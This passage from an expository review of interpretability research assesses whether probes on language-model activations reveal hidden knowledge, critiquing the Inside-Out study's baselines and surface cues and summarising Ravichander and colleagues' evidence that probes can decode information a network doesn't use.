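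The test is also stricter because each training question comes with one right and one wrong answer, and the knowledge score compares only answers to the same question. A probe therefore gains nothing by learning which entities the model knows well, a shortcut that was available in ScientistQA. Too little training data is unlikely to explain the weaker results, because the probe did about as well with 250 training questions for each kind of fact as with 500.

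Surface cues are harder to rule out. The filters allow the same company, record label or author to be the right answer in both training and test, so the probe could learn to score some answers higher whatever the question. It could also learn to score the standard form of a name higher, because every correct training answer matched the reference answer, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. That would give the probe an advantage when the experimenters added the reference answer to the test. The advantage may be small, because the wrong test answers were sampled at a lower temperature and many are ordinary names, but measuring it would require training a text-only model on the same answers.

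The paper's example shows how a cue can remain. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The probe ranks "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above "BMW Group", "BMW engines", "BMW" and "Stellantis", which gives it a perfect score. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also rank both correct answers first. The experimenters removed questions that contain the reference answer, but this question contains only part of it. Zhong and colleagues' name-based classifier also guessed manufacturers better than any other kind of fact.

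Villuri and colleagues found that such baselines can change the conclusion when a model writes its own answers. On their logic problems, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted whether a 4B model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on its activations. The result doesn't directly apply to *Inside-Out*, because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are easier to spot than a wrong spouse or author.

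They also argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but is missed because the threshold is badly placed. A bad threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because ranking answers doesn't depend on a threshold. A model that tends to call every answer correct can still give the right answer the highest score.

Another of their findings is a bigger problem for the claim. When they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, one assignment of the letters made the 4B model's scores rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters to ask whether an answer was correct, but with the opposite assignment. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but they tried only three. The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external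 scores were not trained. Another prompt, or a small model trained on the output probabilities, might close part of the gap.

*Inside-Out* doesn't test whether its results depend on wording, because it uses only one question template for each kind of fact. Its definition covers all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used one to limit computation. The paper is therefore good evidence that a probe can rank answers to new questions better than these three external scores, but weaker evidence that all of the probe's advantage comes from knowledge that the model holds and doesn't express.

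### Decodable information that a network doesn't use

Even a decoder that passes every split shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode information their task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to recover tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using separate data that contained both tenses.

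They split the probing data by word, so that a verb whose tense the probe had to identify in the test didn't occur in its training. This prevented the probe from memorising which verbs are in the past tense. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject and object were singular or plural. For one type of network, the probes' accuracy was:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Training data in which the property can't help |
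|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The ordinary training data were cut to the same size as the restricted data, so the amount of training data can't account for the similarity. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Ravichander and colleagues also report that networks trained on artificial tasks can encode a property well above chance even when that property is random noise with respect to the task.

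These networks are much smaller than current language models, and tense is a feature of the input rather than a stored fact. But the experiment clearly shows that a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use.

To test whether the network uses the information a decoder finds, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Armstrong removed the direction that carries a model's first answer and measured how much of that answer's effect on the second remained. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, at most 15 per cent remained, compared with at least 75 per cent after removing a random direction. For a stored fact, the experimenter could use a swap like those RAVEL tests, replacing "Pakistan" with "France" in Mohammad Aziz's vector, and then prompt the network with a question about where he comes from. If the output is still "Pakistan", the decoder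 may have found a copy of the fact that the network doesn't use for this question.
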